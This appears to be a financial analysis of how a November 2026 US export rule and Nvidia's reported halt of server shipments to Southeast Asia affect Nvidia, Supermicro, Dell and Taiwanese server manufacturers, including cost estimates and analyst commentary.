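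Investors who kept their shares were right to do so. Three weeks later, Nvidia said that China and the other countries covered by the new rules had recently supplied 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. It expected sales there to drop sharply, but growth elsewhere to more than offset the decline. It forecast revenue of $20 billion for the quarter to January 2024 and later reported $22.1 billion.

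The 2023 restrictions covered a much larger share of Nvidia's business than the four countries account for now, and other customers took the chips. That supports the view that Nvidia can redirect most of the chips it can't ship to Southeast Asia. But the 2023 restrictions came at the start of a boom in demand, while in November 2026 investors were asking whether the boom was ending, and chips meant for Asian data centres were being offered for resale. If the outcome is bad, a closer precedent is April 2025, when the shares fell about 7% after Nvidia announced the charge on its H20 chips.

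### What analysts said

Much of the November commentary on Nvidia was about Huang rather than export controls. Reuters reported after the results that analysts saw execution without him as a bigger risk than near-term demand. When Huang returned, David Miller of Catalyst Funds told Kiplinger that this removed "a major source of uncertainty". Neither opinion helps estimate what happens to orders from Johor.

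José Torres, senior economist at Interactive Brokers, wrote on 13 November that evidence of Nvidia chips reaching the wrong hands in China was hurting the whole sector, and that investors feared "tighter regulations and heavier oversight may ding revenue and income prospects", as quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up*. The Commerce Department released the rule three days later, so he was right about the direction of policy.

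His explanation of the share prices is less convincing. Nvidia fell 2% that day and AMD fell 8.8%, which is odd if investors were reacting to where Nvidia's chips were going. AMD had risen 5.9% the day before on hopes that it would win business from Nvidia, and some investors were presumably selling to take that profit.

Those hopes came partly from Sebastien Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair. On 12 November he raised his rating on AMD from "market perform" to "outperform", citing Nvidia's "growing leadership and regulatory imbroglio" as one reason. He expected AMD to stay focused while Nvidia was distracted, and AMD's Instinct AI chips to gain market share. His argument may hold for customers in America or Europe, but it is weak for the four countries, where AMD faces the same rule.

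Two Chinese commentators discussed the rule on 18 November in Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst in Beijing, said the rule could complicate foreign sales because chipmakers and data-centre operators might have to check who ultimately uses the computing power. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a Beijing research institute, thought Nvidia's new committee on national security and export controls would make the company look safer, but warned that it could lead to "self-imposed restrictions" and a gradual loss of Nvidia's competitive edge.

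Zhang and Xiang were writing for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, the day after China's commerce ministry attacked the rule, and they had good reason to stress its costs to an American company. Still, Zhang's warning came eight days before the Financial Times reported a shipment stop that seems to go further than the law requires, and Xiang accurately described the checks exporters now have to make. Xiang thought demand was the larger question for Nvidia, because customers will keep building data centres only if they earn enough from the ones they have.

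Speaking about Huang's return, Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at the insurer Nationwide, told Kiplinger on 23 November that the shares were moving "on emotion, not fundamentals". He argued that Nvidia had not become worth 30% more between Friday and Monday. His point also applies to the shipment stop. If the price can be wrong by hundreds of billions of dollars over a weekend, a move of $20 billion or even $100 billion is poor evidence of what investors think Southeast Asia is worth.

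Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley Investment Management, went further and said on the same day that it was not too late to start buying technology shares again. Thomas Martin of the investment firm Globalt was more cautious, saying that Huang's return had settled one large issue but investors would have to wait to see how the others were resolved. US lawmakers from both parties criticised Huang's return that day and said Congress should further restrict China's access to Nvidia's chips.

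All these comments came before the Financial Times report, and none gives a dollar figure for sales to the region. Analysts' forecasts from before the results are a better guide to how much the stop would matter to them. Subtracting the whole middle estimate of $3.6 billion from Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion leaves $126.4 billion, still more than the roughly $125 billion that analysts expected on the morning of 17 November.

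In the pessimistic case, Nvidia's growth in fiscal 2028 could be about 68% rather than the 75% it expects. That assumes licences are refused for a year and Nvidia can't resell the blocked shipments. The optimistic case requires only that the paperwork takes a few weeks or that Nvidia finds enough buyers elsewhere. As of early December, the optimistic assumptions look more likely, though that could change quickly if the first licence applications are refused.

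## What the stop means for server makers

When the stop blocks a delivery, the server maker is left with an expensive machine. It may already have paid Nvidia for the chips, and the customer may owe little or nothing until the machine arrives. The server maker also earns far less on the machine than Nvidia earns on the chips inside. Supermicro kept 12.7% of its revenue after production costs in the quarter to 30 September 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026), an automated summary of its results filing. Nvidia expects to keep 71% to 72%.

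Thin margins make server makers much more vulnerable than Nvidia to a fall in prices. A delay of a few weeks costs them less, as long as customers eventually take the machines and the server makers can borrow enough to keep building others.

### What a delay costs on a $100 million order

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has ordered $100 million of servers. That would buy about 20 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which start at nearly $5 million each, according to 东方财富网. (The same article prices a single B200 chip at about $500,000, which must be wrong, because a rack holds 72 of them.)

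At Supermicro's margin, the servers cost $87.3 million to build and bring in a gross profit of $12.7 million. The server maker is assumed to have paid for all the parts, hold no deposit and raise money at 7% a year. That rate is a reasonable estimate because Supermicro pays a 7% dividend on one class of its preferred shares, though bank loans may be cheaper.

Interest on $87.3 million then comes to about $118,000 a week, which would use up the gross profit in 108 weeks. But gross profit also has to pay for engineers, sales staff and tax. Supermicro's net income, after all its costs, was only 8.0% of sales in the latest quarter and 3.4% a year earlier.

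| Profit measure | Profit on a $100 million order | Weeks of interest to consume it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit, latest quarter | $12.7 million | 108 |
| Net income, latest quarter | $8.0 million | 68 |
| Gross profit, a year earlier | $9.3 million | 76 |
| Net income, a year earlier | $3.4 million | 28 |

A stop lasting from 26 November to 31 January would add 67 days of interest, or $1.1 million. That is 9% of the gross profit at the latest margin, a cost the server maker could absorb. A deposit from the customer would reduce the interest.

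The delay costs much more if the server maker runs short of cash. *Supermicro eyes faster cash conversion as turnaround times shrink to 74 days* (Hess, 2026) describes Supermicro's effort to get its money back faster. If 74 days is the time between paying for parts and collecting from the customer, a 67-day delay ties up the money almost long enough to complete another order. A server maker that had customers waiting but couldn't borrow more would lose about $11.5 million of gross profit, ten times the interest.

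If the neocloud cancels and the server maker has to find another buyer, a 12.7% discount would eliminate its gross profit, whereas Nvidia could cut its chip prices by about 70% before selling at a loss. For illustration, if the machines lost 1% of their original price each month, the fall in value and the interest together would use up the server maker's gross profit in about 36 weeks. At 2% a month, it would take 22 weeks.

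If server makers across the industry kept accepting chips for the region for four weeks after 26 November, they would be holding about $1.5 billion worth, based on the middle estimate of the region's share. Interest at 7% would cost them $2 million a week, while reselling the chips at a 10% loss would cost them $150 million.

### What the suppliers told Nikkei Asia

On 23 November, Nikkei Asia reported that three unnamed Nvidia server suppliers had responded to the November rule in different ways.

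An executive at one supplier said it had halted all shipments to Southeast Asia since 20 November. 东方财富网 reported that the supplier had also paused new orders from the region, but ZeroHedge, reporting the same interview, said the pause applied only to new customers. The supplier needed more information from its customers before it could apply for US licences. The executive worried that expensive processor boards would go unsold and put the company under heavy financial pressure.

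A second supplier suspended deliveries before the rule took effect. It did so on the advice of its legal department, although the servers complied with the regulations then in force. The third kept shipping but was preparing to seek licences for all Southeast Asian orders placed after 19 November.

The third supplier may be taking a risk, because the licence requirement depends on when goods ship, regardless of when they were ordered. The supplier's shipments would be lawful if they were going to American-owned data centres or qualified as goods already in transit. If it is just treating older orders as exempt, it has probably misread the rule.

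Two of the three suppliers had therefore stopped at least three days before the Financial Times reported Nvidia's instruction. Nobody has said when Nvidia gave the instruction, so it may have influenced them. But one told Nikkei Asia it had stopped because of the work of applying for licences, and the other cited legal advice. Nvidia's instruction would have made the most difference to companies like the third supplier. It would also have protected the cautious suppliers, which might otherwise have lost customers to competitors that were still delivering.

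Holding back a server that the law allows can make financial sense because the possible penalty is far larger than the interest saved by shipping early. US law permits a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal export, or $200 million on the order above. Shipping immediately instead of waiting 67 days saves $1.1 million of interest. If the full penalty were the only risk, shipping immediately would be worth it only if the chance of having to pay were below about 0.6%. Actual penalties are often much smaller than the maximum, and a long wait can lose the customer, but a lawyer who can't yet tell who controls a Malaysian buyer will struggle to promise that the risk is that low.

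A server maker with a US licence could still have to wait for Nvidia. According to 东方财富网, Nvidia has tightened its own checks on end customers and made it harder to get approval to send Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to Southeast Asia.

Nikkei Asia also reported a turn towards Japan and South Korea. Neither country is on the rule's list, so a server maker can sell to a locally owned data centre there without the new country licence. A sale to a data centre with large Chinese tenants would still need a licence.

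### Supermicro's cash

Supermicro is the more exposed of the two server makers the Financial Times named, because it sells mostly AI servers and Nvidia supplies most of the chips in them. Its annual reports have shown that one unnamed supplier, almost certainly Nvidia, accounts for well over half of its purchases.

Its sales have also grown fast, from $11.1 billion in the quarter to June to $19.9 billion in the next, four times the figure a year earlier. Net income reached $1.6 billion, but operations used $434 million more cash than they brought in. This can happen to a profitable company when it has to buy parts for next quarter's orders before customers have paid for the last ones.

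Supermicro had $6.9 billion in cash at the end of September, and $8.6 billion in bank debt and convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares). It can afford to hold some blocked servers, but it can't use the money it spends on them to build servers for other customers.

The gross margin is also hard to predict. It was 17.5% in the June quarter and 9.3% a year earlier, so the 12.7% in the example above is only one recent figure. At 17.5%, the gross profit on a $100 million order would cover 158 weeks of interest.

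On 3 November, 13 days before the Commerce Department released the rule, Supermicro forecast sales of $19.5 billion to $21.5 billion for the quarter to 31 December. *Super Micro Computer in Q1* (2026) reported that the company also raised its full-year forecast to between $72 billion and $82 billion. The middle of that range implies average sales of $18.3 billion in each of the year's final two quarters, less than in the quarter it had just reported. Hess attributes the caution to component shortages.

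Those shortages could soften the effect of the stop. If a lack of parts limits Supermicro's sales, it may be able to finish a Texas order sooner with the memory or processors it can't use for a Johor order.

### The indictment of Supermicro's co-founder

On 19 March 2026, eight months before the stop, US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to Chinese customers. According to the indictment, the group used dummy servers to deceive inspectors who came to check that the real ones were still there. Liaw pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

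Supermicro's shares fell 33% on Friday, 20 March. That one-day fall makes up most of the week's change, and some accounts describe it as a weekly loss.

The fall was far too large to be explained by the loss of one customer. The $2.5 billion was roughly 5% of Supermicro's sales over those two years, and the company earned a thin margin on it. Investors were more likely worried that the government would investigate or penalise Supermicro, or that Nvidia would send its scarce chips to a supplier with fewer legal problems. After March, Supermicro's managers had a strong reason to keep servers unsold rather than risk another doubtful delivery.

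The alleged sales also allow a rough estimate of Supermicro's exposure to the stop. The sales figure in Supermicro's filings is too broad for this because it covers all of Asia, and it is also out of date. If the four countries account for 5% of the company's sales, a stop from 26 November to the end of December would delay about $400 million of revenue and $51 million of gross profit. The unshipped servers would tie up $350 million, about 5% of the company's cash.

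That would not stand out in Supermicro's results. Sales would fall from the middle of its forecast range to the bottom only if the region normally made up about 12.5% of sales and nobody else bought the machines. The 5% could be too high, because it is based on one buyer that Supermicro has presumably stopped supplying, or too low, because the region's data centres have grown a great deal since 2024.

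### Dell's cushion is thinner than it was

Dell also sells personal computers, storage and ordinary servers, none of which normally needs a licence under the November rule. A Malaysian bank can still buy Dell laptops while a nearby neocloud waits for its racks. Dell can also use the cash from those businesses to hold unsold AI servers for longer than a specialist server maker could.

AI servers now make up much more of Dell's business, though. Its revenue from them rose 291% in its latest quarter, according to a headline on 东方财富网. Dell shipped $5.6 billion of AI servers in the same quarter of 2025, when its total revenue was $27.0 billion, so the increase implies about $22 billion of AI server revenue in the latest quarter. If the rest of the business had not grown, AI servers would have gone from a fifth of Dell's revenue to half.

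If the four countries take 4% of those servers, the same as the middle estimate for Nvidia, Dell would normally sell them about $900 million worth a quarter. Its current quarter ends on 29 January, and a stop lasting until then would hold up a little over $600 million of those sales. That is about 1.5% of Dell's revenue, again assuming no growth elsewhere in the business.

Dell's backlog should help it redirect the parts. At the end of October 2025 it had $18.4 billion of unfilled AI server orders, more than three times what it had shipped that quarter. If the backlog has grown in line with sales, other customers are waiting for almost any component that Dell can't send to Southeast Asia, though they may not want a finished machine designed for someone else.

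Coverage of the stop included no public statement from Dell about its sales to the four countries. Dell was also mentioned in Singapore's fraud case in March 2025, so its lawyers had as much reason as Supermicro's to be careful about sales in the region. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) describes broader rules, then under review in Washington, that would have capped the computing power American companies could export to countries from Southeast Asia to the Middle East. The Trump administration dropped them that May. A server maker that expanded in the region afterwards was betting that no similar rules would replace them.

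### Factories in Malaysia

Taiwanese manufacturers, including Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, build a large share of the world's AI servers. Much of their work is for the biggest American cloud companies, which still do not need the country licence to equip their own sites in Singapore or Malaysia.

Some of these customers also buy the chips themselves and pay the manufacturer only to assemble the machines. If those chips are delayed, the cloud company bears the cost, and the manufacturer loses mainly its assembly fee. A neocloud in Johor would usually order complete machines instead, leaving the manufacturer to finance the chips.

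The rule could affect Taiwanese companies in another way, because Malaysia makes servers as well as using them. When Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips, TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* named Supermicro and Wiwynn as companies that might suffer. Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, had described Malaysia as a major production hub.

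The Malaysian permit applies to chips leaving the country, whereas the US licence applies to chips going in. A Taiwanese-owned factory in Johor that assembles servers for Texas might therefore need both, unless an exemption in the US rule covers its work. Supermicro, as an American company, should be able to supply its own Malaysian factory without the country licence. If Taiwanese manufacturers can't, they may have to move the work to Taiwan, Mexico or the United States, and the rule would disrupt sales to customers outside Southeast Asia.

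A chip shortage at server factories in Southeast Asia is so far only a possibility. The Financial Times reported a halt to shipments of finished servers to buyers in the region, and nothing in its account suggests that factories there have run out of chips.

Taiwan's listed companies must publish each month's sales by the 10th of the next month, so its server makers will provide the earliest figures. Any effect on November's sales will be small, because the rule was in force for only 12 days of the month. Even a company that made 4% of its sales in the region and lost all of them would report a monthly total just 1.6% lower. December's figures, due in January, will cover a full month but will still be hard to interpret, because one large delivery to an American customer can easily change a company's monthly sales by more than its total sales to the region.

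### Share prices

Investors' reaction to the stop is even harder to isolate in server makers' shares than in Nvidia's. On 23 November, when Nikkei Asia published its interviews, Huang's return sent chip shares up 14%. Higher expectations for Nvidia's sales tend to lift its suppliers' and customers' shares too, so investors could learn almost nothing about Southeast Asia from a rise in Dell or Supermicro that day.

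The Financial Times report is a better test. Eastmoney (东方财富网) carried the news at 1:25pm on 26 November, five minutes before the Taipei stock exchange closed, and New York was shut for Thanksgiving, so investors in both places had their first full chance to trade on it on 27 November. A fair test would compare that day's share price moves for Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn with Taiwan's main index, and those for Dell and Supermicro with an American index.

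Dell's shares are a poor test of the stop's effect, because the company had just published much better results than expected. Supermicro's are a better test. They fell 33% in March, which shows how sharply they can react when investors think the company itself is in legal trouble. The November stop applied to the whole industry, and reports of it mention no comparable fall at any server maker.

### Do the orders move or disappear?

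If Dell turns away an order from a locally owned data centre, Foxconn should too, because the rule covers advanced chips regardless of who builds them into a server, and Nvidia gave its instruction to its manufacturing partners. The differences between the three suppliers in Nikkei Asia's report may have let some buyers switch suppliers for a few days in November. Otherwise, the buyer has to wait for a licence, move the order to a site in another country or cancel it.

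For a server maker that has already built the machines, the best outcome is a delay. A senior industry insider told Yicai on 28 November that Nvidia had told its partners the suspension was temporary (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026). The Financial Times had left open whether it was. The insider is anonymous and may have been repeating other reports, and Nvidia can only promise to lift its own restrictions.

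Orders that depend on Chinese tenants are the most likely to disappear. An AI chip industry insider told Yicai Global that the region could not use all the computing power it was building if it could no longer sell to China, and expected construction to slow. The sums are large. Thailand this year approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) investment by ByteDance's TikTok that includes adding servers in the country. That figure also covers buildings and power, probably over several years, so server makers would receive much less.

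The region's revenue from computing services also looks small compared with its spending. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, expects computing-centre services in Southeast Asia to bring in more than $10 billion in 2026. At a 4% share of Nvidia's revenue, the four countries would be buying nearly $17 billion of its products a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, since companies that build data centres for their own use earn no rent from them. But if both are roughly right, many buyers were ordering in the hope of finding tenants later. They could cancel quickly if it became illegal to serve those tenants without a licence.

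Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert, told Yicai Global that operators would look for customers outside China or try other chips, including Chinese ones that still need time to mature. An operator that looked for new customers would keep its order with the same server maker, but the order would be delayed until the operator had found them and satisfied its bank. Switching to Chinese chips would give the business to Chinese companies such as Huawei, which can supply both the chips and the servers.

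An order that moves to Japan, South Korea or the United States stays in the industry, but it may not go to the server maker holding the Johor machines. A new buyer in Osaka can get quotes from several companies and choose the fastest. Nvidia supplies chips to all of them, so it can recover the sale while Dell or Supermicro is still looking for a buyer for the original racks.
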